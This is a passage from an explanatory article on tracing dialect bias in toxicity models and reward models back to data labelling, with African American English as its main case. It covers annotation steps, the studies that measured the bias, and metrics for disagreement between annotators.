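# Tracing Bias in AI Models Back to Data Labelling and Differences Between Annotator Groups

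## How people's labels become a model's behaviour

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching judgements to items of data so that a machine learning model can learn to reproduce them. For example, an annotator may label a comment "toxic" or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators are people or, increasingly, language models. A model that learns from their labels can develop an output bias, which is a systematic difference in how it treats groups of people or their language. For instance, it may flag harmless posts from one community more often than those from another. Tracing an output bias back to labelling means finding out whether the model learned it from the labels and, if so, which step in making the labels caused it.

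### One comment, from collection to decision

The Civil Comments archive and Perspective API together show what happens to a rude remark posted on a commenting platform. Civil Comments, one such platform, shut down at the end of 2017 and left about two million public comments in an open archive. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, then paid for human annotators to label them, according to Papers With Code 2's *Civil Comments*. Perspective API, also run by Jigsaw, is a free service that returns a toxicity score for any short text and will close on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service.

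Someone first has to choose the items to label. Here, that choice limited the sample to people who commented on one platform before 2018, so a model trained on it will have had few examples of how anyone else talks.

Labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotators' instructions count a comment as toxic if it meets either condition. A rude remark that wouldn't make anyone leave is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition.

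Designing the task means deciding what annotators see and which answers they can give. The screen might show a remark alone or with the comment it answers. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) treats choosing the set of labels as a separate step, before writing the guidelines on how to apply them. The options might be yes and no, or a scale. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) points out that even a scale can be too coarse if annotators can't record that a comment is slightly toxic. The instructions, questions, answer options and screens together make up the annotation instrument.

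The next step is to recruit annotators, for example through a crowdwork site or a contractor. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators for Perspective were. Once recruited, annotators label the data, and someone combines their labels.

If four of ten annotators call a comment toxic, Civil Comments records the fraction, 0.4. Jigsaw's dataset of Wikipedia comments would record 0, because its labels show only whether a majority chose the attribute, according to TensorFlow's description. Users of Civil Comments can also convert its fractions to binary labels. The version in Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation* uses a cut-off of 0.5, which leaves about 8% of comments labelled toxic and gives the comment in this example the same label as comments that no annotator called toxic.

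Training then adjusts a model until its scores come close to the recorded labels. The model usually receives only the text and the label, with no information about the annotators or their instructions. It gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, and the site using the model hides comments that score above a chosen threshold or sends them to a moderator.

The meaning of a score depends on whether the model is calibrated, which means that its scores match actual frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 100 comments a score of 0.7 each, about 70 of them are toxic. Perspective's scores were not calibrated in ordinary use. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised them against a set that was half toxic, but the toxic share of real comment sections is nowhere near half. Suppose a comment that scores 0.7 has a 70% probability of being toxic when half of all comments are toxic.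 On a site where 8% of comments are toxic, and where the model separates toxic from non-toxic comments equally well, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 17%.

The threshold turns scores into decisions, and these can be wrong more often for some people than for others. The false positive rate is the share of items without a property that a model wrongly marks as having it. For example, if a model flags 12 of 100 harmless comments, its false positive rate is 12%. Computing this rate requires deciding which comments are harmless. Using the training labels would be circular if they are suspected of bias, so careful evaluators use reference labels from a separate round of annotation.

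### Preference labels and chatbots

Chatbots learn from a different sort of label, but the stages are much the same. A developer picks prompts, has a model write two answers to each, tells annotators what "better" means and recruits people to choose. A reward model, which scores answers, learns from their choices. In the usual setup it fits scores r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

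and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. Suppose 70% of the annotators always prefer a blunt answer and 30% always prefer a deferential one. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in favour of bluntness. A standard reward model has no input for who did the choosing, so all that survives of the split is the size of the lead, and a chatbot trained hard on that score can end up blunt with everyone.

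The format of the question also affects what labels capture. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works on annotator disagreement, notes that ratings of single answers and choices between pairs capture related but distinct judgements. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a shift from people making labels to people checking labels that a model has proposed. As a result, the earlier model's tendencies can carry over into the new data.

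Toxicity labels also reach chatbots through tools that filter training text. Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that use Perspective to filter the text that language models train on, and 61 that use it to evaluate language models. When the same tool is used for both, the filter removes text that it wrongly flags, and the evaluation cannot reveal the loss.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

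Labels for the same item differ for several reasons, and they matter to different degrees for bias.

An annotator may label the same item differently the second time. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator whose labels served as the reference relabelled 232 images after about three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. Most of the changes were small. Of the 161 images that got a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class. Labels for text seem to be steadier. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues that found inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

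Individuals also disagree with each other, and keep disagreeing. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to separate this from one person's wavering. They write annotator i's tendency to give item j its correct label on occasion t as

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ stands for the item's true label, βⱼ for how hard the item is for everyone, ρᵢ for the annotator's stable habits and σᵢⱼₜ for the passing state of that moment, such as fatigue. An annotator without medical knowledge who marks a true claim about vitamin D as false, and would do so again next week, shows up in ρ. One who slips on an easy question late in the day shows up in σ.

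Chew and colleagues fitted the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and two months later had reviewed their own and each other's answers. The standard deviation was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across occasions. The item mattered more than the annotator, although four people give only a rough estimate of how much annotators vary.

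Finally, groups of annotators can differ systematically. In the formula, this annotator group difference is the part of ρ that members of a group share. It can be much smaller than the spread between individuals and still matter more, because individual quirks average out over a large pool and a shared tendency does not. Xu and Jurgens report such differences for toxicity, including judgements of African American English, but find that demographic attributes do not consistently explain labels for word similarity or sentiment. They also warn against judging individuals by group averages, because a group that flags more comments overall still contains people who flag few.

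### Why random errors fade and patterned ones stay

Suppose two groups of writers are equally likely to write something toxic, and annotators label 1,000 comments from each. If the annotators mislabel 10% of comments at random, the error rates for the two groups will typically differ by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. With 10,000 comments from each group, the typical gap falls to about 0.4 points. But if the annotators also mislabel an extra 10% of harmless comments from only one group, more data will not shrink the resulting gap. Because the text contains that group's dialect and vocabulary, the model can learn to treat them as part of what makes a comment toxic.

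Reidsma and Carletta showed in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that machine learning can tolerate unreliable labels as long as the disagreement looks like random noise, but that it picks up patterned disagreement just as it picks up real patterns. If the test labels contain the same pattern of disagreement as the training labels, the model scores higher for reproducing it, and its performance looks better than it is.

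Even random errors can bias a trained model, as in work by Gruber and colleagues that Chew and colleagues cite. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, state that with enough data, a model learns the same parameters from measurements with purely random noise as from correct ones, but this is too strong for yes-or-no labels. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, a type of comment that is toxic 90% of the time looks toxic 82% of the time, and one that is toxic 10% of the time looks toxic 18% of the time. Scores move towards 0.5, but they keep their order and each stays on the same side of 0.5. Rare labels are affected most. If 8 in 100 comments are toxic, the same error rate produces about 9 false "toxic" labels and 7 true ones.

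### Two views of disagreement

Calling a label an error assumes that there is a correct one. Standard practice in language processing removes disagreement before training, by majority vote or adjudication, and *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that this practice assumes every item has a single correct label. On this view, any label that differs from the correct one is an error. On the rival view, two people can read the same comment, judge it differently and both be entitled to their judgement. Chew and colleagues express this by giving each annotator their own true value for each item, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is that person's stable departure from the shared reading, μⱼ. An error is then a label that the annotator would reject on reflection.

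Which labels count as errors depends on the standard used to judge them. In the sentence-pair data, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on the rest when the standard was the consensus label, but about a third lower when it was what annotators later said of their own answers. The ninefold figure is partly a product of the method, because the researchers inferred ambiguity from the annotations themselves. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites evidence that the disagreement ratio on an item usually stays constant as labels accumulate, so adding annotators to an item that splits people 60 to 40 tends to give a firmer estimate of the split without resolving it.

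Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, describe two approaches that dataset builders can choose between. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgements so that the labels capture a range of beliefs, while in prescriptive annotation they apply one belief set out in the guidelines. To show the contrast, the researchers gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators and compared how much the annotators within each group agreed.

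The usual measures of agreement between annotators correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For example, if 20% of pairs of labels differ where chance would give 50%, alpha is 0.6. By convention, 0.8 is good and 0.67 is the lowest acceptable value. Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure that is interpreted in much the same way.

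| What annotators received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Chance alone would give about 67% agreement on these posts, so the raw agreement of 74% is weaker than it looks. Surprisingly, the last row shows that a short definition did no better than asking for personal feelings, so annotators who are told that criteria exist, but are given little detail about them, seem to fall back on their own. The 0.78 shows that detailed guidelines can get people to apply one belief, but not that the belief is fair. Overall agreement also masks differences between items and between annotators, as Artstein warns.

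Munir and colleagues call the assumption of a single truth a fallacy that treats disagreement between annotators as technical noise when it is a social signal. However, a moderator still has to either hide a comment or leave it up. Röttger and colleagues also concede that descriptive annotation specifies no right answer, which makes it hard to tell a sincere belief from a misclick.

Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded labels and a stated standard, larger for some groups than for others. The standard depends on whether the investigator assumes that each item has a correct label or that several judgements can be legitimate. In the first case, it may be a written policy as experts apply it. In the second, it may be the spread of opinion in a named population, such as the users of a site or the speakers of the dialect in question. For tracing bias, choosing one assumption and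 stating it matters more than which one is right. Without a standard, a difference between two groups' labels doesn't show which group's labels, if either, are biased.

### Labels among other suspects

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give an example of why the source of a bias matters. A medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women, and adding data on more women improves it. A colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rates women as less suitable, but nothing changes, because the new examples come with the same kind of human ratings the model learned from.

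They distinguish seven sources of harm, shown here with illustrations from comment moderation.

| Source | What goes wrong | In a moderation model |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world itself contains the inequality, even if the data are perfect | A group attracts so much abuse that its name predicts toxicity |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few cases of some kind | Few comments in a dialect |
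| Measurement bias | Features or labels are poor stand-ins for the real quantity, or poorer for some groups | Annotators misread a dialect |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | A word is an insult in one community and a greeting in another |
| Learning bias | Modelling choices widen gaps in performance | A compressed model loses rare usages |
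| Evaluation bias | Test data or metrics do not fit the people affected | Overall accuracy hides one group's false positives |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its intended purpose | A site deletes comments on a score meant for human review |

Annotators' biases fall under measurement bias. The name "aggregation bias" can be confusing, because elsewhere in the annotation literature "aggregation" means combining several annotators' labels, which is unrelated to this bias. The categories overlap, and one model can have several of these biases at once.

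Perspective shows how a trace can fail. Researchers measured its disparities many times over, yet Hartmann and colleagues call them "measurable but not explicable". Nobody outside Jigsaw could establish whether the cause was who annotated, what they were told or which text they saw. An investigator with better records would work through these questions in order:

1. Does the model treat groups unequally when judged against reference labels?
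2. Do the training labels depart from a stated standard more for some groups than for others, and do annotator groups label the same items differently?
3. Which annotation stage produces the departure: the instructions and task design, the choice of annotators, or the way their labels are combined?
4. If the labels change and everything else stays the same, does the model's bias change with them?
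5. Could a cause outside annotation produce the same bias, or part of it?

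## Establishing the output bias: toxicity models and African American English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many African Americans use, with its own grammar and vocabulary. Speakers may leave out "is" ("she at work"), use "be" for habitual actions ("he be working late") or use two negatives where standard English has one ("nobody saw nothing"). In 2019, two research teams showed that toxicity models flagged tweets in AAE much more often than other tweets, and that the human labels used to train those models also marked AAE tweets as toxic more often. This is still the best-known case of an output bias traced to labels. It also shows how easily a trace can go wrong at the first step, because the most convenient way to count a model's errors is to compare its output with the same labels that may be biased.

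### Labels that follow dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, began with two sets of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech models. Crowdworkers had sorted the 24,783 tweets in the Davidson dataset (2017) into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and the roughly 100,000 in the Founta dataset (2018) into hateful, abusive, spam and none. Neither dataset recorded dialect, so the team estimated it with a model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from 60 million geotagged tweets and census data for their locations. The model uses words typical of areas with many Black residents to estimate the probability that a tweet is in AAE.

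This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Tweets that looked more like AAE were also less likely to have the label "none" (correlations of −0.41 and −0.31). The correlation with "hate speech" in the Davidson dataset was close to zero (−0.06), so the association there is with "offensive", the milder of the two negative labels.

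To check that no single word produced the result, Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated the correlations. Almost all of them held. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word in its "-a" spelling, which AAE speakers often use among themselves without hostility.

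A correlation like this could arise even if every label were correct. The Davidson dataset consists of tweets found by searching for terms in Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Some of those terms are common among AAE speakers, so the search returned many AAE tweets that contained a listed term. The dialect model also estimates dialect from a tweet's words, so if the same words make a tweet look like AAE and make it look offensive, the two measures will rise together.

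Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) compared three datasets in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* and found that the origin of the text makes a large difference. In the Davidson dataset, 2.8% of AAE tweets were labelled neutral, against 51.8% of tweets in standard English. In the Founta dataset, the figures were 13.2% and 80.5%. But the pattern reversed in HateXplain, a later dataset that takes some of its posts from Gab, a platform known for hosting far-right groups. There, 45.6% of AAE posts were labelled neutral, against 38.3% of posts in standard English.

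Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the labelling itself. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five labels per tweet in each of three conditions, with different crowdworkers in each. In the control condition, workers saw only the tweet. In the dialect condition they also saw its estimated dialect, and in the race condition they read that the author was likely to be, for example, African American. All workers said whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

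When workers judged whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, their mean answer was 0.55 in the control condition and 0.44 in both the dialect and race conditions, counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they read about the author's likely race. When workers judged whether the tweet offended them personally, only the race condition made a significant difference, lowering the mean from 0.33 to 0.25.

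This experiment is better evidence about the labels than the correlations are. The tweets were the same in every condition, so neither keyword searches nor real differences between dialects can explain why some conditions produced milder labels. The "offensiveness" that annotators record must depend partly on what they know about the speaker.

It is less clear how large that part is. Besides naming the dialect, the instructions stated that certain words and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE, so the drop combines the effect of new information with that of a hint about the expected answer. The researchers note that some workers may also have softened their labels to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were White, so the result doesn't show how AAE speakers would have labelled the tweets, or whether the annotators' racial attitudes mattered. The workers were also not the people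 who had labelled the original datasets. The control labels correlated with the original ones at 0.59 for the Davidson dataset and only 0.33 for the Founta dataset, nearly half of whose crowdworkers were in Venezuela. The team did not train a model on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a model's bias they would remove.

### The trap of suspect test labels

To see whether models learned the pattern, Sap and colleagues trained a small neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back. The model trained on the Davidson dataset had a false positive rate for "offensive" of 46.3% on AAE tweets and 9.0% on White-aligned tweets (those whose words are typical of areas with many White residents). For "abusive" in the Founta dataset, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. The Founta model also missed more of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled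 abusive, hateful or spam, classifying 30.5% of them as "none", compared with 4.2% for AAE tweets.

These are the most quoted numbers in the case, and they are harder to interpret than they look. Measured against the same labels, the Davidson model was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%), because very few AAE tweets were labelled non-toxic. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that all but 49 of the AAE tweets in their test portion of the dataset, or 97%, were labelled toxic, so a model that called every AAE tweet toxic would have been right 97% of the time.

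The 46.3% also includes errors on hate speech as well as on harmless tweets, because Sap and colleagues calculated a rate for each category separately and "not offensive" covers both. In Maronikolakis and colleagues' breakdown of the dataset, which uses a looser cut-off for dialect, 2.8% of AAE tweets were neutral and 4.0% hateful. Annotators had therefore probably labelled more than half of the AAE tweets in the "not offensive" group as hate speech, and some of the "false positives" will be hate speech that the model called merely offensive. Among tweets in standard English, neutral ones outnumber hateful ones by about seven to one, so the 46.3% and the 9.0% cover rather different mixtures of errors.

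Even with correct labels, false positive rates can differ simply because toxic texts are more common in one group's sample. Suppose that 90 of 100 AAE tweets in a dataset are toxic, compared with 20 of 100 tweets in standard English. A model that can detect only the dialect gets the most tweets right by flagging every AAE tweet and none of the others. Its false positive rate is then 100% for AAE and 0% for standard English. A dataset built by searching for slurs can easily have this imbalance.

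Suspect labels can also hide a model's bias completely. For example, speakers of a dialect might find 100 of 1,000 texts in that dialect offensive, while annotators from outside the community mark those 100 and another 200. A model that reproduced the annotators' labels exactly would have a false positive rate of 0% measured against those labels, but 22% measured against the speakers' judgements, because it would flag 200 of the 900 texts that the speakers don't find offensive.

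Another model that agreed with the speakers on every text would miss 200 of the 300 texts that the annotators labelled offensive, and would be only 80% accurate by their labels. A developer who chooses between the models by test score will therefore choose the biased one.

Xia and colleagues argue that false positive rates calculated from such labels are lower bounds, so the real rates for AAE could be higher. This is true if the annotators' only mistake is to mark harmless tweets as toxic, and if the model flags those tweets at least as often as the harmless tweets they labelled correctly. Both conditions are plausible for a model that learned from the same annotators. But a lower bound for AAE is not much use for comparing groups when nobody knows how far it is from the real rate. Establishing an output bias therefore requires evidence that does not depend on the suspect labels. Researchers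 have mainly used large samples of ordinary tweets, new labels from speakers of the dialect, and pairs of texts with the same meaning.

### Ordinary tweets, without toxicity labels

Sap and colleagues ran their models on two outside collections of tweets that had not been selected for abuse. One contained 56 million tweets with estimated dialect. The other contained 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who reported their own race, including 374 African American and 3,184 White people. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its main negative category.

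| Model and category | AAE | White-aligned | African American authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The averages for AAE are more than double when tweets are grouped by dialect, and those for African American users are about one and a half times as high when tweets are grouped by self-reported race. A smaller gap by race makes sense, since many African Americans don't use AAE on Twitter or use it only sometimes. The comparison by race is valuable because it doesn't rely on the dialect model, whose estimates correlated with self-reported race at only 0.21.

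These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the comparison depends on the assumption that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. If AAE tweets really were twice as likely to be offensive, a fair model would produce much the same table. Sap and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and add that testing it would require a deep understanding of the norms around profane and toxic speech. For example, if people swear more in one variety of English but mean less by it, whether the average tweet is "more toxic" depends on whose norms are used to judge it.

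Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, made a similar comparison with more training data and a simpler model. Davidson had also led the work on the 2017 dataset. The researchers trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, using only counts of words and short phrases. They then drew repeated samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used what they called black-aligned language, and from 14.5 million by people who mostly used what they called white-aligned language.

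| Training data | Category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

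Racism in the Waseem and Hovy dataset was the only category that a model assigned more often to white-aligned tweets than to black-aligned ones, and both rates were very low (0.3% and 0.1%). The Waseem labels came from feminist and anti-racism activists recruited as experts, yet the model trained on them still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. Expertise in the subject evidently does not guarantee labels free of this pattern.

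Davidson and colleagues knew that their two groups of tweets might differ in content. The "-a" spelling of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. They therefore repeated the test using only tweets that contained this word, and again using only tweets that contained "bitch". Most of the gaps shrank, and some changed direction. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson model classified 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. A higher rate for white-aligned tweets is desirable here, since the word is more likely to be hostile when a White person uses it. The same model classified 42% of the black-aligned tweets and 35% of the white-aligned ones as offensive. Among tweets with "bitch", the Founta model classified 7.4% of the black-aligned ones and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, a wider gap than in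 the full samples. Vocabulary therefore accounts for part of the disparity, but it is hard to say how much, because the tweets could still differ in their other words.

This replication confirms that the result does not depend on one kind of model or one set of annotators. However, it is only partly independent of the earlier study, because Sap and colleagues had analysed three of the same five datasets and both teams used Blodgett's dialect model. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out real differences in how much abuse the two groups of tweets contain, and that settling the question would require reliable labels for both abuse and race.

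Later researchers have challenged the equal-toxicity assumption more directly. Resende and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, studied Twitter, YouTube and two collections of spoken interviews, controlling statistically for the kinds of words in each utterance, its grammar and its meaning. Most of the tools still gave higher toxicity or more negative sentiment scores to utterances with AAE expressions. Other work repeats the assumption. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran the open model toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in each variety and got mean toxicity scores of 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, but treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless when calculating false positives. The gap in scores shows that the disparity persisted after the models of 2019, but it doesn't justify assuming that the two sets of tweets were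 equally toxic.

In December 2018, Sap and colleagues tested Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, on several sets of tweets. Its toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset. On 100,000 random tweets, the correlation was 0.06 with AAE and 0.04 with African American authorship. Toxic tweets and AAE tweets are both rarer in a random sample, which by itself lowers a correlation, so the drop doesn't mean that the bias had nearly disappeared. Even so, figures from datasets rich in slurs are a poor guide to ordinary use.

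### Labels from speakers of the dialect

The most direct way to avoid this problem is to ask AAE speakers for the labels. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* for models that detect emotions, where wrongly labelling a text "angry" does much the same harm as wrongly labelling it "offensive". They sampled 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half with many features of AAE and half with few or none. Three African American annotators who speak AAE supplied the reference labels for the AAE-heavy half, while the whole pool of annotators labelled the rest.

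SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on general American English and 60% on AAE. Unlike the 46.3% from 2019, the 60% was measured against labels that the model was not trained on, made by people who know how AAE speakers express anger. The model's predictions were also more closely tied to profanity than those labels were, which suggests that some of its errors come from treating profanity as a sign of anger.

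One weakness in the design is that different people set the reference labels for the two halves. If AAE speakers were less likely to see anger in any text, the model would appear to make more false positives on the tweets that they alone had labelled. But Dorn and colleagues found that these annotators generally saw more emotion than the others did, which leaves fewer tweets without anger and should, if anything, lower the false positive rate for AAE. The small number of annotators is a more serious limit. The researchers call their labels "silver" rather than "gold" because three speakers can't represent a whole community.

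### The same message in two dialects

A paired-text test gives a model two versions of the same message, which avoids the question of which group's tweets are more toxic. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless. If the two versions mean the same thing, differences in topic or author cannot explain the gap. The test depends on this equivalence, which is difficult to achieve across thousands of texts.

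Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 toxic prompts in five dialects. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% of the same prompts rewritten in AAE. The rate rose to 43.8% for Chicano English, hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English.

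A filter might react to any unusual spelling, so the researchers also added random typos to the standard prompts. They added enough to shift a separate model's numerical representation of the text as far as the dialect version did. The typos changed the false positive rate by only 0.03 percentage points, so the filter was not reacting to unfamiliar text in general.

The translations are a weaker part of the study. One rewrite turned "unmade bed" into "unmade bed all messed up", which adds meaning as well as dialect, and the filter's score for that prompt rose from 0.07 to 0.69. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, harmless prompts and their AAE versions averaged 0.69, while two different prompts on the same subject averaged 0.56. The researchers translated the prompts back into standard English and found almost no change in toxicity or content, but a translator may well remove the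 very additions that matter, and no native speakers checked the texts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) addresses this problem by testing only on examples that annotators judged natural and for which the model's predictions were stable. In that work, six open-weight language models tended to continue AAE text in standard English, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were the strongest trigger.

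OpenAI's moderation tool behaved differently in Kim and colleagues' test. It flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in either variety, but it caught only 30.0% of the toxic prompts in standard English and 26.9% in AAE. Checking only false positives would have revealed no problem. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five systems in eleven languages for *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They warn that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated, because a system that recognises little in a language also flags little. A test for output bias should therefore count missed abuse as well as false positives.

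Other tests reverse this design by keeping the word the same and changing how it is used. HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, pairs hateful uses of a slur with friendly uses by members of the group it targets. Sabadin and colleagues report that all four models in the original study classified only about 18% to 40% of the friendly uses correctly, labelling the rest hateful, yet classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Each HateCheck case was written to be hateful or not, so its label does not depend on the annotators who labelled the models' training data.

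Language models that judge text show the bias too. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged tweets in AAE more harshly than their standard English versions, and the gap grew when they compared the two versions side by side. Naming the dialect increased the bias for every model and trait, whereas it had reduced bias among the crowdworkers in 2019. Developers now use language models to label data, so an instruction that makes people more lenient towards AAE could make a model harsher.

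### Reward models: a bias without a source

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, looked for the same bias in 17 reward models, whose scores steer the training of chatbots. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and changed the grammar and spelling of both prompts and answers to AAE, using rules that AAE speakers had checked. They then counted how often each model still scored the preferred answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

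In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the prompt and answers were in standard English, a reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN. When both were converted to African American English, with the prompt becoming "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model scored the answer with the PIN higher.

All 17 models also gave lower scores to the AAE versions of answers, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations, and favoured replies in standard English even when the prompt was in AAE. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE and two had no significant preference. This test was also imperfect, because the pairs were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score. Still, the different results leave open whether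 the models gave the first set of AAE answers lower scores because they were in AAE or because a set of rules had made the text slightly odd. In earlier work, speakers rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at 3 out of 5 on average.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found less consistent results in ten newer reward models. Yang changed only the dialect of the question. Eight of the ten models gave different average scores to the two versions, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in AAE. These results make a uniform penalty against the dialect less likely, but they don't contradict the earlier result, because the answers stayed the same and the test could not detect a penalty for answers written in AAE.

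Neither study establishes that labelling caused the bias it found. The annotators who supplied the preferences may have marked down answers in AAE. They may also have seen very few such answers. Mire and colleagues estimated the dialect of the public datasets behind their models and found very little AAE, so the models may never have learned what a good answer in it looks like. The bias could also have come from the pretraining of the language model underneath each reward model. For one provider's reward models, Yang found that the average gap favoured standard English with a base version of Llama and AAE with an instruction-tuned version, so earlier training seems to matter. All of these causes would produce the same gap in a finished model's scores, and neither team tried to separate them by training a model with different labels or more AAE.

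## Testing whether annotator groups label differently

A model may be harsher towards one group's language because annotators from different backgrounds read the same text differently and the training labels reflect some annotators' readings more than others'. Testing this requires annotator-level labels, which keep each annotator's own label as well as the combined one, and a record of who each annotator is. Many datasets lack one or both, so investigators need other methods for them. Where both exist, an investigator can check that the groups labelled the same items, compare how often each group used a label and how much annotators agreed within and between groups, and then fit a statistical model that separates group differences from differences between individual annotators.

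### Same items, then rates and agreement

Annotator groups can seem to differ simply because they saw different texts. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four English datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic comments. In one of them, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. The paper attributes this to sampling, because those comments happened to have more Hindu annotators than others did. Such imbalances can easily arise when each comment has only four or five annotators. The cleanest design gives every item to every annotator, as in DICES-350, where 104 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations.

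Once the items match, the simplest comparison is how often each group used the label. But two groups can use a label equally often and apply it to different items. Suppose women and men each call 40% of comments offensive, but the women mostly pick sexist jokes and the men mostly pick swearing. This difference shows up only if we measure how much the groups agree on individual comments.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned that comparison into a single number:

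group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A version of Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement both within a group and between groups. If alpha is 0.36 among women and 0.30 between women and men, the index is 0.36/0.30 = 1.2. A value of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to who agrees with whom. A value below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, so something other than this category is dividing the annotators.

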